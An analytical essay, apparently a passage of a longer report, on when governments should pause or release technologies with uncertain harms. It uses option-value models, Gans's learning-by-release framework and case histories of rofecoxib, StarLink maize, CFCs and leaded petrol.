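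The losses that firms face are often much larger than 2 per cent. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* cites an estimate that American manufacturers recover about 87 per cent of what they pay for capital. *Plant Level Irreversible Investment and Equilibrium Business Cycles* (Veracierto, 1998) reports that at an auction of an aerospace firm's equipment, machine tools sold for about 31 per cent of their purchase value and structural equipment for 5 per cent. *The Irreversibility Premium* finds, using panel data for 1980–2001, that firms demand a significantly higher return before they make investments that are hard to reverse.

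The steepness near zero is not universal, however. Kandel and Pearson (2002), in *Option Value, Uncertainty, and the Investment Decision*, study firms that can also use a second, fully reversible technology. They find that when the new capital replaces that technology, the extra return a firm should demand is insensitive to how reversible the capital is.

### Why the two-period example behaves differently

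In the two-period example, the effect of a cost of reversal is proportional to L, while in the firm's problem the effect grows fastest when the cost is smallest. The effects differ because the firm might reverse much more often than the government. In the example, everyone learns once whether the technology is harmful, and the government withdraws at most once, with a probability of 0.2, so a small L adds a small expected cost. When the price is near 100, a firm that can sell without loss would switch back and forth constantly, and even a tiny charge for each switch would add up.

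Suppose a government learns each year whether a technology will yield 10 or lose 10 in the coming year, with even chances, and that releasing it again is free. If withdrawal is also free, the government uses the technology only in good years and gains 5 a year on average. A bad spell lasts two years on average, so a withdrawal prevents an average loss of 20 and is worth making at any cost below that. Now suppose the news comes every month, with a twelfth as much at stake each time. A bad spell then lasts two months on average and loses about 1.7. A withdrawal that costs 2 is no longer worth making, so the government leaves the technology in use through good and bad months, and the release is worth nothing on average. To be negligible, the cost of reversal has to be small compared with what is at stake before the news next changes, which may be far less than the technology's total value.

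The case for waiting therefore depends as much on how the evidence changes over time as on the cost of reversal. If researchers find that a chemical causes cancer, later studies will rarely overturn the finding, and the government will probably withdraw the chemical only once. The release rule, in which the effect of L is proportional to its size, suits this case. A pesticide that is worth its side effects only in years of heavy infestation is closer to the firm's case, and so is a product whose rivals keep improving and failing. For these products, a government can ignore the case for waiting only if reversal costs almost nothing.

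The two accounts agree about releases that are barely worthwhile. When the probability of harm is 0.24, for example, even an L of 2 makes waiting better. The firm always decides at such a margin because it can keep waiting until the price has moved far enough. The two-period government can wait only one period, so it has to decide at whatever probability of harm it faces.

### Waiting can also be irreversible

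These calculations leave out the lasting damage that delay can do and the chance that delay makes a later release harder. Abel and colleagues represent a harder later release as a higher purchase price in the second period, which makes the option to buy later less valuable and so strengthens the case for buying now.

Dixit and Pindyck calculate the effect in a continuous-time model where a machine's purchase and resale prices can diverge. The machine costs 3 today and resells for 1. If both prices stay fixed, the firm should invest when an index of demand reaches 6.58. If the purchase price rises by 20 per cent a year, perhaps because rivals are using up the best land or mineral deposits, the threshold falls to 3.07. At 40 per cent a year it falls to 2.47. If the resale price instead falls by 20 per cent a year and the purchase price stays fixed, the threshold rises only to 6.72. The expected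 purchase price affects the decision to invest much more than the expected resale price, which has little effect because the firm invests when demand is far above the level at which it would sell.

In the release example, let x be the extra one-off cost of releasing in the second period instead of now, for instance because the developers have moved on and someone must reassemble the team. The government pays it only if the technology turns out to be harmless. Let g be the average benefit that delay destroys in each later period, such as the work of patients who died before a medicine reached them. With δ at 1, the government should release now if

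b − μd + (1 − μ)x + g > μL

With the example's numbers, L must be below 10 + 4x + 5g. If g is 0, raising x from 0 to 1 raises the limit on the L the government can accept from 10 to 14. If x is 5, half the benefit of a period's use, even an irreversible release is as good as waiting. A pause with a 50% chance of becoming permanent has the same effect, because it halves the 8 that waiting was worth.

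Lasting losses from delay matter most when the future counts heavily. Without them, the largest L that a government can accept under the release rule shrinks towards zero as δ grows. If delay also causes a loss of 1 in every later period, the largest acceptable L at δ = 5 rises from 2 to 7, and it never falls below 5 however large δ is. Someone who objects to a release because its harm might be permanent should therefore also ask whether the harm from a pause might be permanent.

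### When better information favours less caution

In the all-or-nothing example, the prospect of learning more can only favour holding back. Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that this does not always hold. The effect depends on how a slight increase in today's activity changes the best payoff a planner can expect later, given today's choice and the planner's beliefs at that time. If this marginal effect is a convex function of those beliefs, the prospect of better information favours more activity today, and if it is concave, less. In many problems it is neither, and then there is no general answer.

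Better information can favour more use when the government can scale a release up or down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chemical leaves a residue nobody can remove. Using an amount x in a period yields a benefit of x − x²/2. At the end of the second period, the residue does damage of θ(x₁ + x₂)²/2, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts used in the two periods and θ is equally likely to be 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful).

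A government that expects to learn nothing sets its use of the chemical at 0.5 in each period. One that will learn θ after the first period uses 0.6 in that period, even though the residue is permanent. It then cuts its use to 0.2 if the chemical proves harmful and raises it to 1 if harmless. Because it can cut back after bad news, the expected damage from one more unit today is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the government that will learn nothing.

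Unlike in the model of wild land, earlier use here makes later use more damaging, and the government can compensate for earlier use by using less later. Mäler and Fisher's proof that better information favours caution requires that the benefits of the two periods add together. This condition fails when later benefits depend on how much the total has changed since the first period.

In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), Charles Kolstad distinguished greenhouse gases, which people cannot take back out of the air, from spending on emission controls, which they cannot recover. The prospect of learning more can be a reason to hold back on either emissions or spending. The permanence of the gases affects today's choice only if bad news could make people want to emit less than nothing. Otherwise they can respond to the news by emitting less. In the chemical example, the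 government wants to use 0.2 even after the worst news, so it never wishes it could remove the residue.

Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that even a simple climate model fails to meet Epstein's conditions. They proved that the prospect of learning lowers today's emissions if a planner who expected to learn nothing would already plan to stop emitting later. This condition is hard to meet for a technology that people expect to keep using.

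After a release, a government can sometimes offset early use by restricting later use. This works to some extent for a persistent chemical whose harm depends on the total amount. It does not work when the harm continues or spreads without further use, because restricting use would not stop it. The argument for caution still holds in that case, and a large L is a sign of such harm.

### Where the comparison with a firm breaks down

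When a firm sells a machine, the resale price reflects what the machine is worth to the buyer. A government that withdraws a harmful technology wants its use to end, so it has no buyer and usually has to pay to withdraw it. Dixit and Pindyck allow for this in the case of firms that must restore the land when they close a site, which makes the resale price negative. The loss from reversing a decision can therefore exceed the full purchase price.

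The firm in these models also knows the resale price in advance, or at least how it will change, but a government often learns how well a withdrawal works only by trying one.

Reversal can be harder for both firms and governments than the simple models imply. Abel and colleagues note that a steel company wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when other steel companies don't want to buy one. Similarly, if a government withdraws a widely used product, all its users need a substitute at the same time, which is when substitutes are scarcest.

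Results for single firms may not carry over to whole economies either. Veracierto found that irreversible investment had no effect on business cycles in a model of the American economy, although it mattered a great deal to each plant. Baley and Blanco (2026) estimated from data on individual firms' investment that the gap between purchase and resale prices doubles the persistence of fluctuations in total capital. They disagree about how far the separate decisions of many firms offset one another. A government that makes a single release decision for a whole country has no other decisions to offset it.

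Caution in releasing technologies does not guarantee that fewer harmful ones will be in use in the long run. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* shows that a firm that cannot sell its capital sets a higher standard for buying it, but also gets stuck with capital it no longer wants, and so may hold more on average than a firm that can sell freely. Likewise, a society that is reluctant to release technologies but cannot withdraw them may have more harmful ones in use than a society that releases them readily and is good at withdrawing them.

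Finally, a firm can follow the price of steel without building a steel plant, but the harms of a technology that a government has paused may not show up until people use it.

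## Does it matter whether harms show up only after release?

It matters because the value of a pause depends on what people learn during it. In the example, a pause is worth 8 if people learn about the harms during it and 2 if they don't, while releasing at once is worth 4 even if nobody can undo it. So if harms show up only in use, pausing is worse than an irreversible release, and the government has to decide how widely to release the technology while it is still learning about the harms.

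The release rule assumed learning by waiting. Under the opposite assumption, learning by release, harms come to light only because people use the technology. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said of AI's risks in a 2025 interview that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

### Gans's model

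In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024, conference draft) examines whether such a delay would make sense if the harms can be discovered only through use. The article published under the same title (Gans, 2025) reaches the same general conclusions.

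The model has two periods. In the first, the government chooses the scale of release, x, from 0 (nobody uses the technology) to 1 (everybody does). Use at scale x yields a benefit of bx and, if the technology is harmful, causes damage of dx. Because d is greater than b, a government that knew the technology was harmful would want nobody to use it.

If the technology is harmful, evidence of this arrives by the end of the first period with probability x. Releasing it to half the users therefore gives an even chance of finding out. A harmless technology never produces such evidence, so any evidence is conclusive. If none arrives, the government uses Bayes' rule to lower its probability of harm from μ to

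μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

In the example, the probability that the technology is harmful, μ, starts at 0.2. If no harm appears in the first period, that probability falls to 0.11 after a half-scale release and to zero after a full-scale release. Without any release, it stays at 0.2, because harm could not have appeared.

The government then chooses the scale for the second period. If it can withdraw the technology completely and at no cost, the expected value of starting at scale x is

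x(b − μd) + δ[(b − μd) + μx(d − b)]

The last term is the value of learning, since with probability μx the government finds the harm and avoids a net loss of d − b. In the example the expression comes to 2 + 8x, which increases with x, so the government should release to everyone (x = 1) and get 10.

The government may even release a technology that it expects to do net damage in the first period. If the chance of harm is 0.3, a release with free withdrawal is worth 5, although the technology loses 2 on average in the first period. Pausing was worth 7 when time alone revealed the harm, but it is worth nothing when only release does, because the government would be just as unwilling to release the technology a period later.

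Full release has a positive expected value when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 0.4 in the example. Gans's draft has a minus sign in place of the plus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.67. That limit is inconsistent with his own objective function, which gives full release an expected value of −5 when the probability μ is 0.5.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, the people who got it in the first period keep it, and the government can use bad news only to protect everyone else. This subtracts δμx²(d − b) from the expected value and leaves 2 + 8x − 6x² in the example. The best scale is

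x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/[2δμ(d − b)]

The best scale for the first release is two-thirds of users, which is worth 4.67, compared with 4 for a full release. A larger first release makes evidence more likely but leaves fewer people to protect, so learning is most valuable when half the users have the technology. The government releases to more than half here because it also expects to gain from the first period itself. The draft's formula for the best scale has a different numerator and gives five-sixths, which is worth only 4.5.

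As the chance of harm rises, the best irreversible release shrinks. The government should release to everyone if the chance is at most one in seven, to half if it is one in four, and to about 41 per cent if it is 0.287. Above 0.287 it should not release at all. Gans's draft puts this limit at 0.33 because he checks whether a first period with no sign of harm would persuade the government to expand, but not whether the whole plan is better than doing nothing. At 0.3, even the best partial release has an expected value of −0.64.

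### When learning speeds release and when it slows it

Gans compares each case with one in which the government expects to learn nothing. He calls the government optimistic if μ is below b/d, so that it would release the technology without further information, and pessimistic if μ is above b/d. He uses "lab learning" for evidence that arrives without anyone using the technology, which is a form of learning by waiting.

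| | Release is reversible | Release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by release | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The results for learning by waiting are the familiar ones, including the reason to hold back that Acemoglu and Lensman found.

"Faster" here means that the first period's use becomes more valuable, which does not always change the government's decision. At a probability of 0.2, an optimistic government would release a reversible technology to everyone even if it expected to learn nothing. Learning by release changes its decision only when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.40. For an irreversible release, learning makes the government more cautious between about 0.143 and 0.25, and more willing to release only between 0.25 and 0.287. The argument for accepting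 an expected loss to learn is therefore much stronger when the government can withdraw the technology afterwards.

Gans considers only releases that are fully reversible or fully irreversible. His model extends easily to the cases in between, although the arithmetic that follows is not his. If the people who already have a harmful technology bear the residual loss L, a release to everyone pays as long as μ is below

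(1 + δ)b / [d + δ(b + L)]

At a probability of 0.2, the value of starting at scale x is 2 + 8x − 0.2Lx². The best scale is therefore 20/L, or full release if L is 20 or less.

| L | Highest μ at which full release pays | Highest μ at which some release pays | Best first-period scale at μ = 0.2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | two-thirds | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.30 | full | 6 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | full | 8 |
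| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | full | 10 |

If the harm would show up with time alone, the government should release the technology at once only if it can reverse at least two-thirds of the loss. The threshold for a full release falls to one-third when the harm shows up only through use.

### What research can find during a pause

Few technologies fit either assumption exactly. Suppose that research during a pause has a probability q of revealing the harm if there is one, and that a full release reveals it for certain. A pause is then worth 2 + 6q in the example, and a full release is worth 10 − 0.2L. More generally, an optimistic government should prefer full release to a pause if

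b − μd + δμ(1 − q)(d − b) > δμL

This is the release rule with an added term for the harm that only release would have revealed. If research is certain to find the harm, release beats a pause only when L is below 10, as before. If research has a 50% chance of finding it, L can be as high as 25, and if the chance is less than one in three, even an irreversible release beats a pause. When the future counts five times as much, the limit on L falls from 10 to 2 if research is certain to find the harm, but only from 25 to 17 if it has a 50% chance.

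The value of q depends partly on whether anyone does the research. A government that declares a pause but funds no research has made q small by its own choice.

The answer also depends on the kind of harm. Gans argues that laboratory results carry over when the process works the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs, medical treatments, building codes and the safety of physical products. They carry over badly when the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI may make students harder to assess and so less motivated, but it may also give them new ways to learn, and laboratory studies would capture only the immediate effects. A change to a social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term and still alter behaviour once everyone has it. Gans does not try to compare the accuracy of what we learn in the laboratory with that of what we learn after release, and the case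 for a pause depends on that comparison.

People have recognised some harms only after a technology was in use. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, cites two inventions of the chemist Thomas Midgley, the refrigerant freon and leaded petrol. Freon released chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, and a trial in a few thousand kitchens would not have revealed this. People may also test for the wrong thing. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

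These cases show that harms can escape notice before release, but not how often they do. Few people remember products that failed their tests and never reached the market, so a list of well-known harms will consist largely of those that testing missed. Late discovery also doesn't prove that earlier research would have failed. Engineers could presumably have tested a few boilers until they burst if anyone had thought boilers were the problem.

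### How large a release has to be to teach anything

Gans's most doubtful assumption is that the chance of finding a harm equals the share of people who use the technology. Under this assumption, a trial on 1 per cent of users would find a harm only 1 per cent of the time. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, recommends small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause. That advice makes sense only if small trials are more informative than they are in his model.

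A small trial can often reveal a technology's harms before wide release. Suppose that a drug has 10 million potential users in a country and gives one user in 1,000 a distinctive illness that nothing else causes. A trial with 3,000 users, or 0.03 per cent of the potential users, has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one case.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning from a limited release is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users and κ is the number at which learning becomes certain. Because α is less than 1, the chance rises steeply at first and then flattens out. They cite the example of Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the AI company Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they describe as designed to produce information about risks before wider deployment. They also note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted sandboxes,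 which let firms try out products on a limited number of customers, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. The spread of sandboxes shows that regulators find them useful, but it is little evidence of how many harms they catch.

Small trials are much worse at detecting a harm that also occurs for other reasons. Suppose the drug instead raises the risk of a common disease from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. That is also one extra victim per 1,000 users, but no single case shows that the drug was responsible. Researchers would need to follow about 160,000 users and as many non-users to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

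Detecting this kind of harm also requires comparing users with non-users. The precision of that comparison is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the population using the technology. It is greatest when half the population uses the technology and zero when everyone does. Gans's assumption that full release is the most informative therefore fails for diffuse harms. Researchers could still compare people before and after release, but anything else that changed at the same time would also affect the result.

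The table shows how these differences affect the example when μ is 0.2. The last row covers the case where a release to half the population is certain to reveal the harm.

| How the chance of finding a harm depends on x | Best scale, L = 0 | Value | Best scale, L = 30 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only at large scale (x²) | 100% | 10 | 80% | 4.4 |
| In proportion to scale (x), as in Gans's model | 100% | 10 | 67% | 4.7 |
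| Rising steeply, then flattening (√x) | 100% | 10 | 49% | 5.1 |
| Certain once 1% use it | 100% | 10 | 1% | 8.0 |
| Needs a comparison group, 4x(1 − x) | 54% | 9.0 | 38% | 6.3 |

If 1 per cent of users are enough to reveal the harm, a trial release of that size is almost as good for the government as a pause in which the harm would become clear with time, even if nobody can undo the release. The original release rule then applies again, and a full release is better than the trial only if L is below 10. A diffuse harm calls for a partial release even when withdrawal is free, because a full release would destroy the evidence.

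A trial must also test the product people will eventually use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, distinguishes learning that carries over to later systems from learning tied to one brittle design. A firm that rushes into full use may learn a lot about a system it will soon replace, whereas a pilot built around evaluation methods that also work on later systems can be valuable without large-scale use. The model concerns productivity, but the same problem arises with harms. If developers keep changing a product after its trial, finding no harm in the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

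A government can also learn from releases in other countries. Gans notes that this tends to produce too little learning overall, since each country benefits from what the others find out. In the example, a government whose neighbour releases the technology to everyone can pause, learn the result and get 8. If the release is irreversible, the neighbour gets 4. Each would prefer the other to go first, and if both wait, each gets 2. The incentive to wait for the other disappears when L is below 10, because an immediate release is then worth more than 8.

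### Signals that are slow or misleading

Some harms take time to appear, however many people are exposed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning as dependent on both the scale of use and how much time has passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a large release observed briefly and a small one observed for a long time can both miss a side effect that would appear only at large scale after enough time. They assume that nobody can reverse a release, and they favor a cap on how fast it grows.

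When harms are slow to appear, the case for releasing a doubtful technology in order to learn is weaker. In Gans's reversible case, full release is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of 0.40. That limit falls to 0.31 if only half of harmful technologies would show harm in the first period, and to 0.26 if only a tenth would. The limit is 0.25 when a government expects to learn nothing from release. A first period without visible harm is also less reassuring. In the example, if only a tenth of harmful technologies would show harm in the first period, seeing none at full scale should lower the chance of harm only from 0.2 to 0.18.

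If a technology looks worthwhile on average, a longer delay before harms show up can strengthen the case for a full release over a small trial. Suppose that the technology will be in use for ten periods of equal weight, and that a harm shows up after n of them, both in a full release and in a trial too small to matter for the total. The full release earns 2 per period while people wait for the evidence, but if the news is bad, everyone suffers L in each remaining period. The full release is better than the trial if L is below 10n/(10 − n), which is about 1.1 if the harm shows up after one period and 10 if it takes five. When the evidence takes longer, a trial gives up more benefits and leaves fewer periods in which its findings could help.

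That comparison holds L fixed, but L often grows while people wait. If L starts at zero and rises by more than 2 with each period of use, the small trial is better when the evidence takes five periods to arrive.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models one way this could happen. People do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and tend to copy whoever does better. Skills improve with practice and fade with reliance on AI. AI can improve performance at first, so early results look good while the skills needed to go back are fading. A temporary rise in AI's benefit, for example during a period of low prices, can leave the population dependent on it even after the benefit returns to its old level. Two populations with the same level of adoption and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how skill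 is divided between users and non-users, so a government that monitored only the averages could miss the problem. The result is theoretical, supported by simulations, and how fast real skills fade is a separate empirical question.

False alarms are the opposite problem, and Gans's main model excludes them. Suppose that a harmless technology sets off an alarm with probability f, and that the government then withdraws it for good. If withdrawal is free, a full release is worth 10 − 8f instead of 10. At f = 0.25, the release is still worth 8, compared with 4 if the government ignores alarms, and the government should act on alarms as long as f is below 0.75. If it can bring the technology back after finding its mistake, it loses less, but it may have to pay repeatedly for withdrawing and releasing.

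### When the first sign of harm is a catastrophe

All of this assumes that some of the harm can still be prevented once evidence of it appears. Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his article for general readers, limits the argument for learning by waiting to "non-existential risks". Learning by release needs the same restriction, and probably a stricter one, because the first evidence of harm from some technologies could be a disaster that withdrawing them would not repair.

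Suppose that a harmful technology gives a warning first with probability w. The warning comes with the usual damage of 40, after which the government withdraws the technology and suffers L. Otherwise the first sign is a catastrophe with a total loss of D. In the example, with δ at 1, a full release is better than never releasing only if

w(40 + L) + (1 − w)D < 90

Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the ordinary damage (D = 400). Even if withdrawal causes no loss (L = 0), the warning must come before the catastrophe in at least 86 per cent of harmful cases. If the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad, the figure is almost 99 per cent. If L is 30, the two figures rise to 94 and 99.5 per cent. The option to withdraw is worth nothing in cases where the warning does not come first.

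A small trial helps if the size of the catastrophe depends on the number of users, as when a building material proves flammable. It helps much less if any single user could cause the whole loss. A trial with 1 per cent of users then still exposes everyone to the danger, though a catastrophe is less likely during the trial than after full release. If the chance of catastrophe is proportional to the number of users, a trial without one lowers the probability only from 0.2 to 0.198, so the government still faces nearly all of the original risk when it expands the release.

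For such technologies, q matters far more than the reversibility of the release, since only evidence gathered before release can arrive in time. Research can help without reproducing the catastrophe by looking for an earlier stage of the same process, such as the smouldering of a material before it burns, and so can raise w as well. A planner who expects warnings should be able to say what they would look like and who would notice them. Even then, a warning is useful only if the government can still remove the technology from use.

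## How well have technologies in wide use been withdrawn?

Withdrawal has worked best for products made by one company and used up quickly, and worst for materials that spread through air and soil. Four cases cover this range: the painkiller rofecoxib, StarLink maize, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer, and leaded petrol. All four were eventually withdrawn, so they do not show how often governments fail to withdraw a harmful technology.

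### From warning to action

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. A warning came the next year from Merck's VIGOR trial, which gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and gut damage, but that more of the patients taking it had heart attacks. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the other group's hearts, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether they were right.

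In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with the painkiller rofecoxib, but it required only precautions on the label. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after its APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. More than 80 million people had used it by then, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

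Faster action was possible in principle. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reconstructs what European health records contained at the time and finds a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks from the third quarter of 2000. Of the 685 heart attacks in the databases among people taking rofecoxib, 49 date from 2000 and the other 93 per cent came later, though many of those would have happened anyway. The researchers also knew which drug to look for, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had to distinguish this signal from any false alarms about other drugs.

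StarLink was a maize engineered to produce Cry9C, a protein toxic to some insects. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registered it for animal feed and industrial uses only, because the agency could not rule out that the protein causes allergies. EPA's *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein* explains this concern. In September 2000 a coalition of campaigners found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled more than 300 products, and the developer, Aventis, stopped selling the seed within weeks. Farmers have not planted it since 2000.

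CFCs went on sale around 1930 as refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited production. Later amendments ended nearly all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

Leaded petrol took the longest to withdraw, although it had the earliest warning. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and in 1925 the makers suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee, which had only a few months, found no good grounds for a prohibition and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for most of the research over the following decades. The EPA set its first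 limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme.

| | Rofecoxib | StarLink maize | CFCs | Leaded petrol (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 1999 | 1998 | About 1930 | 1923 |
| First serious warning | 2000 | Allergy doubt 1998, found in food 2000 | 1974 | 1924 |
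| Decisive action | 2004 | 2000 | 1987 | 1973 |
| Time from warning to action | 4 years | Weeks after discovery in food | 13 years | 49 years |
| Time from action to disappearance | Months | About 7 years for traces in grain | 80 years or more | 23 years for road fuel; the lead remains |
| Known cost | $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits | At least $170 million in two settlements | About $235 billion worldwide | About $600 million in 1986 |
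| Harm stopped | Nearly all new harm | Unknown, since nobody confirmed any | Further growth; the damage itself is receding slowly | Average blood lead down 78 per cent by about 1990 |
| What remained | Injuries already suffered | Almost nothing | Gas in the air and in old equipment | Lead in soil and bones, and lasting effects on people exposed as children |

The costs are not comparable. Merck's $4.85 billion compensated people for past injuries, so it measures the damage from the release more than the cost of withdrawing the drug. Of the StarLink money, $60 million went to Taco Bell franchisees for lost sales and $110 million to farmers who had not grown StarLink but whose maize had lost value. The leaded petrol figure is the EPA's 1985 estimate of the extra cost of refining, and the agency expected the benefits to be several times larger. The CFC figure comes from a 1997 study for the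 Canadian government that estimated the benefits up to 2060 at $459 billion, excluding health benefits.

### Why harm outlasts production

Rofecoxib leaves the body within days of the last dose. The European databases contain no heart attacks among users from 2005 onwards, as expected once nobody could buy the drug. The lasting harm was to people who had already had heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a possible total of 1.3 million of these events worldwide, calculated by applying the rate from the APPROVe trial to all 80 million users. The true number is probably lower, because patients in that trial took the drug for up to three years and many ordinary users took it for much less. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused on the order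 of 100,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Maize also disappears quickly if nobody replants it, because people and animals eat the harvest. StarLink stayed in the food supply, although farmers had planted it on less than 1 per cent of American maize land, because elevators and mills combine grain from many farms. Handlers then had to test for it, and they ran more than 4 million tests on over 4 billion bushels. EPA (2007) reported that by 2006 more than 99.99 per cent of 412 million bushels tested negative. The agency found that further testing gave no added protection to public health, and the FDA withdrew its advice to test in April 2008, when EPA (2008) published its final conclusion.

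CFCs, by contrast, stay in the air for decades after they are emitted. CFC-12, one of the most common, has an atmospheric lifetime of more than 100 years, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which some 230 scientists prepared for the governments in the Montreal Protocol. With a lifetime of exactly 100 years, 74 per cent of the gas would still be in the air 30 years after the last emission, and 37 per cent after a century. Emissions also continue after production stops, because old refrigerators and insulating foams contain large amounts of CFCs that leak out over decades.

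The ozone layer is therefore recovering slowly. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). At that pace, they would return to that level around 2075. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later date for Antarctic recovery, the 2070s.

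The size of the ozone hole still varies a great deal with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, produced the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering 10.5 million square miles at its greatest extent (NOAA 2026). Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. By that estimate, the withdrawal has so far made the hole about 9 to 16 per cent smaller. The withdrawal has done far more by preventing growth in production. Had production kept rising by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year, an extreme assumption, the gases would have destroyed more ozone and added 0.5 to 1 °C of global warming by mid-century.

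Lead does not decay, but people absorbed less of it almost as soon as refiners cut it from petrol. In national surveys, the average American's blood lead fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91. Food companies stopped using lead solder in cans over the same years, so petrol does not account for the whole fall. Among American children aged one to five, the median fell from 15 in the late 1970s to 0.7 in 2013–14.

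But lead that settled on roads and soil keeps returning to the air as dust. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues used the chemical fingerprint of lead in London's air to estimate that up to 40 per cent of it came from leaded petrol, which Britain had stopped selling about two decades earlier. The effects on people last as well. Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that about 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre as children, a level linked to lower intelligence. UNICEF estimated in 2020 that one child in three worldwide was above the same level, though much of that lead now comes from battery recycling, paint and other sources. Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

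Production can therefore stop completely while s, the share of harm stopped in the formula for the residual loss, stays small. A government that wants to know s before a release should ask how long the material lasts and where it goes. Chemists can often answer both questions in a laboratory, even when nobody yet knows whether the material is harmful.

### How much of a recalled product comes back

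A product recall can leave most of the units already sold uncorrected. At a workshop in 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65 per cent of the units covered by its recalls. That figure includes goods still in warehouses and shops, which are easy to retrieve. For products that consumers had already bought, the rate was about 6 per cent.

Car recalls are much more successful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, found in 2011 that owners had brought in about 65 per cent of recalled vehicles on average. Each car has an identification number and a registered owner, so the manufacturer can write to the person who has it, whereas the maker of a toaster seldom knows who bought it.

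In the example, if a recall reaches 65 per cent of users and costs nothing, L is 10.5, which is just too high for immediate release to beat waiting when the two periods count equally. If the recall reaches 6 per cent, L is 28.2, almost the same as with no recall. Recalls achieve more than these rates suggest, because some owners throw a dangerous product away or stop using it without telling anyone, and others had done so before the recall. Even so, a planner needs evidence about the particular kind of consumer product before assuming that a recall will remove most units from use.

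### What made some withdrawals cheaper

Having few producers helped in every case. Merck alone could end sales of rofecoxib, and Aventis controlled StarLink seed. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and lead additives, so governments could regulate a few factories instead of millions of drivers and refrigerator owners.

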